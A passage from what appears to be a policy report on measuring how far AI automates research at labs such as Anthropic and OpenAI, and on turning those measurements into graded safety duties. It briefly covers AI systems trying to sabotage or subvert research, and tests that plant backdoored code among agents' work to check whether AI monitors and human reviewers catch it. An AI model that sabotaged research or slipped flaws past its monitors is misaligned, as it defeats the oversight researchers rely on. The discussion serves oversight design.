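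A growth rate is also a lagging indicator. METR needed a series of finished models to estimate one, and its result is an average over roughly a year. If the pace had climbed steadily from 1× to 2.8× during that year, the average would still be 1.9×, well below the company's pace at the end of the year. There is no particular reason to think this happened, but it would be consistent with the headline figure.

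METR limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks, and Lorica points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Research questions often have no clear answer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

People outside a company also see only its released models. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone would support a different account, in which capabilities jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise improved at their old rate. Public benchmarks can also show an acceleration that has little to do with automation. Epoch AI found strong evidence of faster progress in three of four capability measures since 2023, seemingly because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. These models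 improved two to three times as fast as others, but several curves fitted the data well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. A new training method can thus produce an acceleration as large as the one METR found at Anthropic, even without automated research.

OpenAI has proposed pretraining loss as a measure that avoids benchmarks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss since GPT-3.5, and Kaplan (2026) replied in December with Anthropic's record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But pretraining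 loss does not reflect anything the model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches it to solve science problems and write code. It could help to set a limit on capabilities, but it does not measure automation because it does not show whether people or AI made the progress.

### What staff believe about their own speed

Asking researchers how much AI helps them is cheap and quick, but their answers are unreliable. In a trial in early 2025, METR (2026) found that experienced software developers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent longer. The developers believed that AI had sped them up by about a fifth, so they overestimated its effect by about 40 percentage points.

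AI tools have improved a lot since then, and METR thinks they were likely speeding developers up more by early 2026. METR could not measure how much in its later trial, because cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour changed who took part, and it could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. Such experiments will probably get harder as automation rises, because the extra effort needed to complete tasks without AI will keep growing.

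Surveys have also improved. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI affected both the speed and the value of their work. Speed can increase much more than value. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the gain in value is small if the project hardly needed a dashboard. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast. The median gain in value was between 1.4× and 2×, depending on the wording, even though METR had designed two of the questions to produce roughly the same answer. If a duty applied once the gain reached 2×, the choice of question could determine whether a company had to meet it.

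Even the value figures may be too high. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier findings. Seven people gave at least two answers of 10× or more. METR could look at the public work of two of them and was confident both had exaggerated. The sample was also hardly representative, because only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied.

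There are similar doubts about a report from Anthropic's staff that the company's Mythos model had made them about four times as productive. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explains that on a straightforward reading, AI would have to help Anthropic as much as if every technical employee, working without AI, could do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Redwood thought it very unlikely that AI was helping this much.

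METR still thinks companies should run surveys, but suggests asking about value instead of speed, and asking managers or people who study productivity instead of asking researchers about themselves. That should reduce the bias, but nobody knows by how much, which makes the correction of little use in a rule. Companies could also learn to produce convenient answers, since staff who know that an answer of 2× will bring more monitoring have a reason to say 1.8×.

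### Counting agents, code and money

Companies can also count AI agents and the workdays they contribute, which does not depend on anyone's opinion. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for every human workday in November 2026. By that count, agents contributed about 85 per cent of all workdays. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August.

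These figures are objective but hard to interpret, because a day of an agent's effort may produce a breakthrough or nothing at all. They also depend on what counts as effort. Anthropic has said that its Claude sessions spend around 80 per cent of their time waiting for human input, so including idle time could make a count of agent hours five times as high.

One large project can also dominate the ratio. Pistillo and colleagues describe how OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to produce a computer-checked solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about how fluids flow. That is 110,000 agent workdays of eight hours each. In a research organisation of 1,000 people, the project would add 5.5 to the month's ratio, even though the way those people do their ordinary work would not have changed.

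The share of code written by AI can hardly rise further at Anthropic, where AI already writes more than 90 per cent of the code added to the codebase. The amount of code can still grow. Anthropic reported eight times as much code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) calculated that the increase still implied researchers were more than twice as productive, but some of his colleagues at METR disagreed.

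Chan and colleagues look for more informative things to count. They propose fourteen metrics, which a company would obtain in four ways:

- From experiments: AI's scores on tests of research skill; how AI alone compares with people alone and with mixed teams; how often the company's oversight catches an AI system told to sabotage research; tests for misaligned behaviour; and the yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given performance.
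- From surveys: staff views on their use of AI and its benefits, and the part AI plays in high-stakes decisions.
- From daily operations: how researchers spend their time, how often AI's work turns out to have defects, and how often AI systems try to subvert real research.
- From company records: the number and performance of researchers, how the company divides its computing power among activities, computing's share of research spending, and a list of the actions AI may take with or without human approval.

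The comparison between AI and mixed teams could be especially useful near the top of the scale. If people who work with AI do no better than AI alone, they are no longer adding much to the result. But the comparison is expensive, because a company has to recruit skilled people and give them the same tasks as the AI. It also shares the general faults of tests. Chan and colleagues note that most existing tests cover software engineering, that answers can leak into training data, and that the tests soon saturate. Tests of AI alone do have the advantage of indicating what AI could do in research before a company lets it.

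Financial metrics are much easier to collect, but they respond to many things besides automation. If a company spends $600 million a year on computing and $400 million on researchers, computing is 60 per cent of its research budget. Doubling the computing spending alone would raise that share to 75 per cent, and a rule tied to the share would count the purchase of more chips as automation. Headcount can understate automation, since a growing company can hire researchers and automate their work at the same time.

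Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together. More AI involvement in high-stakes decisions would be worrying if defects in AI's work were also rising, but less so if they were falling.

### Who does, checks and decides

Apollo Research divides the work into execution, review and decision-making, which helps to explain why so many measures are becoming less useful. Most published numbers, including shares of code and agent workdays, describe execution. Companies have handed almost all of that part over to AI, so Pistillo and colleagues argue that these numbers are already saturated or soon will be. Review is also well on its way to being automated, with people examining less than 0.01 per cent of what AI agents do. Measures of decision-making have the most room left to track further automation.

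For the choice of research questions and experiments, Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies report automation levels for each type of task and flag any line of research in which AI leads every task. The flag is useful because an overall figure of 26 per cent could describe a company where AI leads about a quarter of the tasks in every project, or one where it runs about a quarter of the projects from start to finish. They also propose that companies report how much computing power AI agents may use on experiments at their own discretion.

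To track who authorises costly or irreversible steps, a company would list the decisions it reserves for people and report any case in which an AI agent made one anyway. The list cannot show whether people are really making those decisions, so Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting flawed proposals among the genuine ones and counting how many of the flawed ones people reject.

They recommend the same technique for review. A company would plant flaws, such as a code change containing a backdoor, across its agents' work and count how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. Airport security in the United States already tests luggage screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto their screens. Apollo has run tests like this on AI monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but nobody has published one for the human reviewers who come after the monitors.

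Unlike most of the measures so far, this one gets more precise if a company puts in more effort. If reviewers miss 10 per cent of the planted flaws, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way with 100 flaws and about three with 400. The test probably overstates how well reviewers normally do, because both people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test. It measures how well oversight works, not how much research AI does, but if weak oversight is the danger that a safeguard addresses, it may be better to measure oversight directly.

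### How fine a rule each measure can support

The table compares the main measures. The entries on lag assume that a company collects the data promptly.

| Measure | What it captures | Lag | Does it saturate? | Who can observe it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work at AL4 or above | How much research AI leads | A month or two | Not yet; the share at AL3 or above nearly has | The developer, and outsiders who can see its records |
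| Growth in benchmark scores | Pace of progress on well-specified tasks | Several months to a year | Single tests do; a combined index does so more slowly | Anyone for released models; the developer and invited evaluators for the rest |
| Tests of research skill | What AI could do | None; it leads actual use | Quickly | Anyone with access to the model |
| Pretraining loss | Strength of a model before reinforcement learning | Short | Not in the way tests do | The developer |
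| Staff surveys | Perceived gains | Short | No, but answers are biased | The developer |
| Agent workdays per human workday | Amount of AI effort | Short | No ceiling, but it loses meaning as it grows | The developer |
| AI's share of code | Execution only | Short | Already above 90% at Anthropic | The developer |
| Computing's share of research spending | Spending on machines relative to people | About a quarter | Slowly | The developer; outsiders can estimate parts of it |
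| Permissions and reserved decisions | What AI has authority to do | None, if the list is current | Only once AI may do everything | The developer, and auditors who can check its systems |
| Planted flaws | Whether oversight works | Weeks | No | The developer, or a tester with access |

The permissions list is the most exact of these measures. An auditor can check, for example, whether an AI agent may start a large training run without a person's approval. A rule could attach a duty to each permission without any argument over percentages. The list is also timely, because a company has to grant the authority before an agent can properly use it. But it covers only what AI may do, and a company could still require a person's signature on every decision long after that person had stopped thinking about them, so the list needs to be used alongside the planted proposals.

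The share of work at AL4 is probably a good enough measure for setting widely spaced steps. Grading errors of the size considered above would place Anthropic's August figure anywhere from 20 to 42 per cent, so steps 5 or 10 points apart would mostly be triggered by grading error. Steps about 25 points apart would be more sensible, with a separate step when any important category reaches AL5. Even then, Anthropic's figure of 26 per cent would have been almost exactly at the first step. An outside panel that re-rated a sample of tasks could justify narrower steps if it agreed closely with the grader.

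Measures of acceleration are even less precise. The top of METR's confidence interval is nearly twice the bottom, so thresholds would need to be at least a factor of two apart, at 2× and 4× for example, for one estimate to reliably distinguish them. The choice of analysis widens the range further. Such an estimate is too rough for a duty that changes at 1.6× and again at 1.8×, but it can support a judgement that progress has roughly doubled, and it would be a useful check on a company whose automation figures looked suspiciously low.

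Surveys, code counts and agent workdays shouldn't trigger duties on their own. Companies should still publish them because they are easy to collect and available early, and a sudden rise in any of them would be a good reason to run one of the slower measurements ahead of schedule.

A company would also have to measure often. Between February and August, the share of Anthropic's research that Claude led rose by about 25 percentage points, which is one full step on the scale suggested here. If a company automating at that rate measured every six months, its safeguards could be one step too low for most of that time. Quarterly readings would halve the delay, and monthly ones seem feasible for an index that AI largely compiles.

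## Turning a measurement into a level of safeguards

A developer that has measured its automation still needs a rule for converting the result into duties. The simplest rule, making duties proportional to the share of research that AI leads, works badly if the worry is the speed of progress, because the last few points of automation can add far more speed than all the earlier ones combined. Under that rule, a company at 26 per cent would have to adopt 26 per cent of the full package of safeguards, and one at 52 per cent would have to adopt twice as much.

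### Amdahl's law

Suppose a project would take people 100 days without AI. AI takes over a share f of the work and does it s times as fast, while people do the rest at their old speed. The people's part then takes 1 − f of the original time, and AI's part takes f/s of it. Dividing the old time by the new time gives the overall speed-up, S:

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

By Amdahl's law, if AI does a share f = 26 per cent of a 100-day project s = 10 times as fast as people would, people need 74 days and AI needs 2.6, so the project goes 1.31 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the 74 days of human work would limit the speed-up to 1.35.

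| Share of work AI takes over | AI works 10 times as fast | AI works instantly |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.31× | 1.35× |
| 90% | 5.3× | 10× |
| 99% | 9.2× | 100× |

If AI completes automated tasks instantly, raising the automated share of research from 26 to 36 per cent increases the overall speed-up from 1.35× to 1.56×, while raising it from 89 to 99 per cent increases the speed-up from 9× to 100×. A proportional rule increases the required safeguards by the same ten points in both cases. The slope of the formula is S² × (1 − 1/s), where S is the overall speed-up and s is the speed-up on automated tasks, so each extra point of automation adds speed roughly in proportion to the square of the current speed-up.

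The effect of measurement error grows in the same way. If a measured share of 26 per cent could be wrong by five points either way, the ceiling on speed lies between 1.27× and 1.45×. At 90 per cent, the same error puts the ceiling between 6.7× and 20×. The share of work that AI leads is therefore a less precise guide to speed at high levels of automation, where speed is more worrying.

### Where the formula fails

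The figures for Anthropic do not fit the formula. Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research work in August, which under the formula allows a speed-up of at most 1.35×. But METR estimated that Anthropic had been improving its models at 1.9 times the old rate, and even the part METR tentatively attributed to AI comes to about 1.7×. Both figures could be inaccurate, but more likely real research violates several of the formula's assumptions.

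In the formula, f is a share of the time people would need without AI, but Anthropic built its index from a sample of tasks. The ceiling is 2× if the tasks that Claude leads used to fill half of the researchers' time, and 1.11× if they used to fill a tenth of it.

The 26 per cent also leaves out work that AI speeds up without leading, such as the 64 per cent or more at AL3. Suppose this work goes twice as fast, the AI-led work goes ten times as fast, and the remaining 10 per cent goes at its old speed. A 100-day project would then take 32 + 2.6 + 10 = 44.6 days, a speed-up of 2.2×. These speeds are invented, but most of the gain could come from work that a measure of AI-led research does not count.

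AI-led work still needs people, which limits how much AI can speed up research. At AL4, a person supervises the task and approves the result. If that takes a fifth of the time the person would have needed to do the task, AI can't speed the task up more than fivefold. A company with 99 per cent of its work at AL4 would then work 4.8 times as fast. The figure of 100× applies only if nobody checks what AI does. A duty to check AI's work properly would therefore slow research down as well as make it safer.

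Computing power is probably the most serious omission. An experiment that needs a cluster for three days takes three days no matter who designed it. But researchers with better AI can choose their experiments more carefully or learn the same thing from smaller ones, so a shortage of chips doesn't impose the fixed speed limit that Amdahl's law would imply. Economists model this kind of partial substitution with a different formula, and Anthropic and its critics have disagreed about which numbers to use in it.

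### From productivity to pace

When Anthropic's staff reported that Mythos had made them about four times as productive, the company still thought it was far from doubling its rate of progress. It estimated that a doubling would take an uplift about ten times as large as the one it observed, which would mean roughly 40×. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks about 5× would be enough. His model of progress in software, meaning better training methods and algorithms, is:

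software progress = labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

The calculation has three steps:

1. If researchers work four times as fast with the same computing power for experiments, software progress goes 4^0.55, or about 2.15 times, as fast.
2. Software accounts for about two-thirds of AI progress, and larger training runs account for the rest. The overall pace is therefore 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75×.
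3. For an overall pace of 2×, software progress must go 2.5 times as fast, which takes a labour speed-up of about 5.3×.

At 40×, the same formula gives a pace of about 5.4×, though Greenblatt trusts it only for increases below about thirtyfold. He is also unsure of the exponents, and finds a labour exponent of 0.7 or 0.3 somewhat plausible. A doubling would then need a labour speed-up of 3.7× or 21×. For it to need Anthropic's 40×, the exponent would have to be about 0.25. If Anthropic and Greenblatt mean the same thing by uplift, Anthropic must believe that computing power limits research slightly more than Greenblatt considers plausible.

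They may not mean the same thing. Greenblatt distinguishes four meanings of a tenfold uplift:

- AI helps as much as if everyone worked ten times as fast without it.
- AI helps as much as if the company had ten times as many staff without it.
- Last week's work would have taken ten times as long without AI.
- AI did 90 per cent of the work.

Greenblatt's formula uses the speed of each person. Having ten times as many staff would help less than making each person ten times faster, because people have to coordinate and some steps must wait for others. Basing the estimate on last week's work also gives too high a figure, because nobody would have done some of that work without AI. If Anthropic meant only that its survey result would be 40 by the time progress doubled, Greenblatt does not dispute the claim. But a survey answer with no definite meaning is not useful for setting a duty.

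The table shows how much faster researchers would have to work for AI progress to double. The entry for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is Greenblatt's reading of its model.

| Estimate | Labour speed-up needed for a 2× pace |
|---|---|
| Redwood Research, labour exponent 0.7 | 3.7× |
| Redwood Research, central case | 5.3× |
| AI Futures Project | about 8× |
| Cotra, at the start of an acceleration | 4× to 9× |
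| Cotra, after several months of it | about 10× |
| Redwood Research, labour exponent 0.3 | 21× |
| Anthropic, taking its survey literally | about 40× |

Cotra notes that her 10× is close to the 12× some Anthropic staff have reported informally. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that the 12× was among the highest answers in Slack polls, and that METR gave the polls little weight because staff had not thought hard about their answers. Greenblatt's formula would convert 12× into a pace of 2.9×.

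Kwa started from the eightfold rise in code per person at Anthropic rather than from opinions. If researchers spend about half their time coding, and code and other work matter equally, research output grows with the square root of the amount of code, so eight times the code gives 2.83 times the output. This estimate changes little if code and other work are somewhat better or worse substitutes for each other, but it depends heavily on how valuable the extra code is. In an earlier trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines with AI. Adjusting for a figure near the middle of that range lowers the estimate to about 2.1. One of Kwa's colleagues suggested that much of the code might also have very little value, which could lower it to about 1.6. Kwa settled on roughly 2.5×. Greenblatt's formula converts the range from 1.6× to 2.83× into a pace between 1.2× and 1.5×,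 which is well short of a doubling in the spring of 2026.

A more direct method is to give people a fixed task and time them. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of working time to make a training script run faster, with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8×. Because everyone did the same task, nobody could inflate the result by doing extra work of little value. But the pilot covered only one task, and it compared two AI models rather than AI with no AI. Even if a gain of 1.8× applied to all research labour, it would raise the pace by only about a quarter under Greenblatt's formula.

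Even a perfect measure of labour would not show how much of a company's acceleration is due to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company with faster researchers has good reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. Allowing for this, he puts AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration below half, compared with METR's tentative 80 per cent. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the explanation, but experiments also use computing power.

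The contributions of labour and experimental computing power are hard to separate because part of the gain comes from increasing both together. In an invented example using Greenblatt's formula, tripling both inputs triples software progress, a gain of 2 over a baseline of 1. Tripling labour alone would raise progress to 1.83×, and tripling computing power alone would raise it to 1.64×, so the separate gains add up to only 1.47. Any rule for dividing the remaining 0.53 between the two inputs is partly arbitrary, but the choice affects a scale that counts only acceleration caused by AI. If Anthropic's total pace is 1.9×, AI's part is about 1.7× under METR's split and below 1.45× under Tadepalli's.

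Lawmakers can avoid most of these disputes by not converting one measure into another. Duties that address speed can depend on the total pace of progress, whatever caused it. Duties that address weak oversight can depend on the share of work AI leads, because the need for checking grows with that share even if progress doesn't speed up.

### Four shapes of rule

Whichever measure is used, a rule converts it into a duty from 0 (nothing beyond ordinary practice) to 100 (the full package of safeguards). The table applies four shapes of rule to research acceleration (x). All except the single step reach the full package at 3×.

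| Shape | Rule | Duty at 1.5× | At 1.9× | At 2.8× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 0 below 2×, 100 from there on | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Staircase | 25 more at each of 1.5×, 2×, 2.5× and 3× | 25 | 25 | 75 |
| Straight line | 100 × (x − 1) / 2 | 25 | 45 | 90 |
| Rising curve | 100 × ((x − 1) / 2)² | 6 | 20 | 81 |

A straight-line rule sets the level of safeguards at 100 × (x − a) / (b − a), where x is the measurement, a is the point at which duties begin, and b is the point at which they apply in full. Raising the fraction to a power above 1 makes the level rise slowly at first and then more steeply.

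A steepening curve makes most sense when the measure is the share of work AI leads and the concern is speed. Amdahl's law converts that share into a speed-up. If AI does its part instantly and safeguards rise in a straight line with the speed-up, the full package would apply at 67 per cent automation, whereas a rule proportional to the share would require only two-thirds of it. The assumptions hold too poorly for the 67 per cent to be taken literally, but a steepening curve still describes the link between share and speed better than a straight line does.

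The case for squaring is weaker if the measure is already speed, because squaring then mainly lightens the early duties, from 45 points to 20 at 1.9×. Measures of pace lag behind research by months, so there is a better argument for bending the curve the other way. Duties would then rise quickly at first, and the company would have most of them in place before the fastest period. The straight line is a reasonable compromise. It is also the natural choice for reading quotas and similar oversight duties, where twice as much AI work needs about twice as much checking.

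### A staircase from 2025

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposed two levels of safeguards. The paper came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from universities, companies, civil society and government policy, and its authors include researchers at Chinese and Western institutions.

| | Threshold One | Threshold Two |
|---|---|---|
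| What AI agents do | Automate most internal research and engineering | Dramatically accelerate improvement towards catastrophic capabilities |
| Test | Giving up AI agents would cost the company more productivity than laying off half its engineers and researchers | Agents could reach such capabilities quickly, for example within a year, with under 100 times the computing power of a leading training run and a handful of people with ordinary technical skills |
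| Duties | Understand in detail how the company trains, tests and assures its systems; detect agents that seriously misuse computing power | Tell the home government quickly about potentially catastrophic risks; secure critical software against theft by AI, insiders and well-funded attackers |

The duties at each threshold suit its concerns. Threshold One concerns who does the work, and its duties are to keep people informed and monitor agents. Threshold Two concerns speed and theft, and its duties are to warn governments and protect the software. "Catastrophic capabilities" here means the ability to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people.

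Threshold One is also lower than it sounds. A company meets it when its full staff without AI agents would get less done than half its staff with them. AI then helps at least as much as doubling the workforce would. Even if doubling the workforce were as good as doubling everyone's speed, Greenblatt's formula would give a pace of only about 1.3×. By this estimate, Anthropic has probably passed Threshold One, and did so well before it reached its own threshold of 2×. A company could check whether it meets the threshold by having a few teams work without agents for a month, although this would be expensive and very unpopular with staff.

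Threshold Two has clear duties, but it is much harder to apply because there is no agreed way to tell when they are due. Clymer and colleagues propose no metric for it, since they think nobody can yet specify in advance what evidence would show that AI is about to improve so quickly. They also accept that AI may never cross this threshold.

Clymer and colleagues call their thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action". They want developers to strengthen control and security measures gradually as automation rises, with the two thresholds as deadlines along the way.

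They also estimate that most safety practices take over two years to prepare, which is a serious problem for any rule that waits for a measurement. Between February and August 2026, the share of research that Claude led at Anthropic rose by about four points a month. At that rate, it would go from 0 to 100 in about two years, so a company would have to start work on a two-year safeguard before the share rose above zero. A graduated rule can therefore only govern duties that a company can put in place within weeks or months. For other duties, the law would have to set a starting date or require preparation from the outset.

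### A worked example with an uncertain estimate

METR's estimate for Anthropic can test the shapes against real uncertainty. The central figure was 1.9×, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5× to 2.8×. Uncertainty about a multiple tends to extend further above the central figure than below it, so a log-normal distribution (a bell curve on a scale of multiples) is a sensible way to read the interval. With a median of 1.9× and the upper half fitted to the 2.8× bound, the distribution gives a 40 per cent chance that the true pace exceeds 2×.

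The chance that the company is above 2× depends on where the curve is centred. The midpoint of the published interval on a logarithmic scale is 2.05×, and a curve centred there, rather than at 1.9×, gives a chance of 56 per cent. The interval therefore doesn't settle whether the company is more likely to be above or below 2×.

With a single threshold at 2×, the central estimate leads to no duties, but there is about a 40% chance that the company should have the full set. On the straight line from 1× to 3×, the central estimate gives a duty of 45, with an interval from 25 to 90, though values near the middle are much more likely than values at the ends. Under the same log-normal assumption, the duty would miss its correct level by about 13 points on average, compared with 40 under the single threshold.

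The single threshold does better when the estimate is far from it. If the central estimate were 1.3×, with the same proportional uncertainty, the true pace would almost certainly be below 2×, and the average error would be less than two points, compared with about nine on the straight line. A continuous scale needs precise measurement everywhere, though a small mistake changes the safeguards only slightly, whereas a single threshold needs precision only near 2×, where a mistake can wrongly add or remove the whole package. On the straight line, the dispute over whether Anthropic's indicator of 1.97× counted as "less than 2" would have concerned one and a half points of duty.

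A continuous scale does not help with large errors, though, and METR's results varied widely with its choice of method. Its analyses ranged from 1.1× to 2.9×, which corresponds to duties from 5 to 95. When it included other developers' models, it found 1.4×, which corresponds to a duty of 20. A continuous scale therefore needs an agreed method even more than a single threshold does, because almost any change of method alters the duty.

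The rule also has to specify which models count. The rise in published estimates that Mowshowitz traces would have raised the duty from 25 to 45 in about six weeks, partly because the last estimate included unreleased models. Unless the rule requires a company to count unreleased models from the start, the company's duties could jump because outsiders have seen more of its models, and it could keep those duties low by showing outsiders less.

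### Floors, averages and upper bounds

A formula needs a few more settings before anyone can apply it. The most basic is a floor, the minimum duty that applies even when the measurement is zero. The floor should at least include the duty to measure, since a company that doesn't measure its automation can't find out whether it owes more. With a floor of 10 and the rest of the line scaled to fit, a pace of 1.9× gives a duty of about 50 instead of 45.

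Averaging several measurements reduces chance variation, but it also delays the rule's response. If automation rises by four points a month, the average of the last three monthly readings is about four points below the current level, and the average of the last twelve is about 22 points below it. Averaging also doesn't correct consistent grading errors, which are probably larger than the random ones. Averaging over three months seems long enough.

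It makes more sense for duties to rise automatically with the measurement but fall only after a review. If they also fell automatically, a company could drop safeguards after a single reading that was low by chance, and might have to rebuild them a month later. But under this rule, chance alone will push duties up over time. Suppose each monthly reading has a random error of about five points, and automation stays the same for a year. The highest of the twelve readings will, on average, be about eight points too high, and duties would stay at the level set by that reading. Requiring two high readings in a row before duties rise would remove much of this effect and delay a justified increase by only a month.

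The choice between the central estimate and the upper bound matters most. In METR's case, the central estimate gives a duty of 45 and the upper bound gives 90. The upper bound is more cautious, and it gives companies a reason to help evaluators reduce the uncertainty, which the central estimate does not. Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. If better access had narrowed the interval to between 1.7 and 2.1, a duty based on the upper bound would have fallen from 90 to 55.

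However, an upper bound also penalises honest evaluators. An evaluator that admits to more sources of error will report a wider interval, which leads to heavier duties, so companies would prefer evaluators that sound more certain. A company might also try to influence the estimate itself, which outside checks would have to address. A reasonable compromise is to use a level that the true pace has only a one-in-five chance of exceeding. For Anthropic, that level would be about 2.2×, and the duty would be 62. Lawmakers would have to set the method for calculating the interval as well as the level.

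### Writing the duties down

A duty of 45 out of 100 has to be translated into a specific requirement before anyone can follow it. This is easy for some safeguards, such as a waiting period for new frontier models. The wait could run from Anthropic's present 14 days to 90 days, the top of Amodei's recommended range, so a duty of D would require a wait of 14 + 76 × D/100 days. At a duty of 45 the wait is 48 days, and METR's interval gives a range from 33 to 82. An error of 0.1× in the estimate changes the wait by about four days. Rounding to whole weeks would create steps, but they would be too small for anyone to fight hard over. Bank capital is similarly easy to scale, because it can be set to the penny.

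Security is much harder to write down this way, because most controls are either present or absent. Lawmakers could give each control a number of points and require a company to reach a total. Suppose a separate network for model weights is worth 40 points, approval by two people for access to them 20, background checks 15 and staff training 10. A company that needed 45 points could get them from the approvals, checks and training, and skip the separate network, which is the most important control. Lawmakers could prevent this by fixing the order in which companies must add controls, but the requirements would then rise in steps.

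Some disclosure requirements can increase gradually. A company can be required to report quarterly or monthly instead of yearly, and to describe more incidents. But a requirement to tell the government about a particular dangerous capability either applies or doesn't.

Timing also limits how continuously safeguards can scale. If a company measures its automation each month, its duties change at most twelve times a year, and it needs notice before each change. The staff who read AI agents' work, for example, can't double their output on the day a new figure arrives. The company would have to hire ahead of the measurement, and would probably ask for fixed bands so it could plan.

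A fully continuous scale is therefore impractical to draft, so controls would be added in steps, while waiting times, reading quotas and staff numbers would rise gradually between them. If the steps were at 1.5×, 2× and 3×, a company with an estimate of 1.9× would still have a two-in-five chance of having wrongly escaped the 2× controls. But it would already be under the 1.5× controls, and its waiting times and quotas would be nearly the same as at 2×.

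## What graded rules in banking, taxation and labour law have shown

The case for graded safeguards rests partly on the claims that companies distort their behaviour to stay on the right side of a sharp threshold, and that graded duties take effect earlier than a single threshold would. AI developers have too little experience with either kind of rule to test these claims, but carmakers, employers and banks have decades of it. Their experience provides strong evidence of distortion, but much weaker evidence that graded duties take effect earlier.

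### Fuel-economy steps

Economists use the word "notch" for a point where a tiny change in behaviour causes a sudden jump in a tax or subsidy. Sallee and Slemrod (2012), in *Car notches*, studied notches in the US Gas Guzzler Tax, which applies to cars that burn a lot of fuel, and in the mandatory fuel-economy labels on new cars. Suppose a car rated at 20.0 miles per gallon owes $400 less tax than one rated at 19.9. Raising the rating from 19.9 to 20.0 then saves the manufacturer $400 per car, but raising it by another few tenths saves nothing more. Sallee and Slemrod found evidence that carmakers precisely manipulated their ratings so that cars just qualified for the better treatment. If carmakers had ignored the notches, about as many cars would have landed just below each one as just above it.

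Some of this may do a little good, since a carmaker can improve a rating by making the car slightly lighter, which saves fuel. But carmakers put the effort into models near a notch, which may not be the ones where savings are largest or cheapest.

The result suggests that a stepped scale may not end gaming, because these policies already have several steps. Carmakers apparently thought a better number on a label was worth some trouble, even though the labels impose no tax. AI developers might feel the same way about a published safeguard level, even if moving up a level added little burden.

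### French firms with 49 employees

A French firm takes on several duties at once when it reaches 50 employees. It must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 per cent of payroll, form a health and safety committee, start a profit-sharing plan and send the government monthly details of its labour contracts. Large dismissals also become more expensive.

Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2012), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, measured its effects with tax records from 1995 to 2007. The records cover about 2.2 million firms a year, and the main results come from about 200,000 manufacturers. The method relies on a regularity called a power law. In most countries the number of firms falls smoothly as size increases, and a graph of this on logarithmic scales is close to a straight line. The French line has a break in it:

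- Too many firms have between about 46 and 49 employees. These include firms that would have grown further without the duties.
- The number of firms drops sharply at 50 and stays unusually low for some distance above it.
- The straight line then resumes at a lower level, because firms that bear the duties employ fewer people than they otherwise would.

American firms show no such bulge below 50, so the number itself is unlikely to explain the French pattern. From the drop in the line, Garicano and colleagues calculated that the duties cost firms as much as a 2.3 per cent tax on labour would. They put the loss to the economy at 3.4 per cent of GDP, or 1.3 per cent if wages could fall freely to absorb the cost.

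The bunching of firms at 49 employees is hard to dispute, but the GDP figures depend on a model of the whole economy and don't measure the harm done by the threshold alone. Much of the loss comes from unemployment, and the continuing cost per worker matters more than the one-off cost of crossing the threshold. If France phased in the same duties between 20 and 80 employees, the spike at 49 would shrink, but large firms would still pay the continuing cost. The figures also cover only lost output, not what workers gain from safer workplaces or a say in how the firm is run.

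Portugal's labour laws, by comparison, have several firm-size thresholds. Garicano and colleagues note that Portuguese firms don't cluster at one clear size, but a study by Braguinsky, Branstetter and Regateiro still found that the laws substantially affected productivity. Evidence from two countries isn't conclusive, but it suggests that having several thresholds makes distortion harder to see without necessarily reducing it.

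Gourio and Roys (2012), in *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation*, model the French duties as a payroll tax plus a one-off cost that a firm pays when it first reaches 50 employees. The one-off cost gives even a growing firm a reason to delay reaching that size. AI developers would have a similar reason to delay reaching a step that required them to build something expensive, such as a separate secure network.

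Avoiding a threshold would probably be easier for an AI developer than for a French employer, who has to forgo hiring someone. A developer could let AI do the same work but ask engineers to make a few more small decisions, so that a grader records AL3 instead of AL4. Avoidance would also be harder to detect, because economists found the French bulge by counting hundreds of thousands of firms, and there are only a handful of leading AI developers. A regulator would have to look for a company whose readings stay just below a step quarter after quarter, or whose official measure stops moving in line with its other measures.

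### A graded limit on bank payouts

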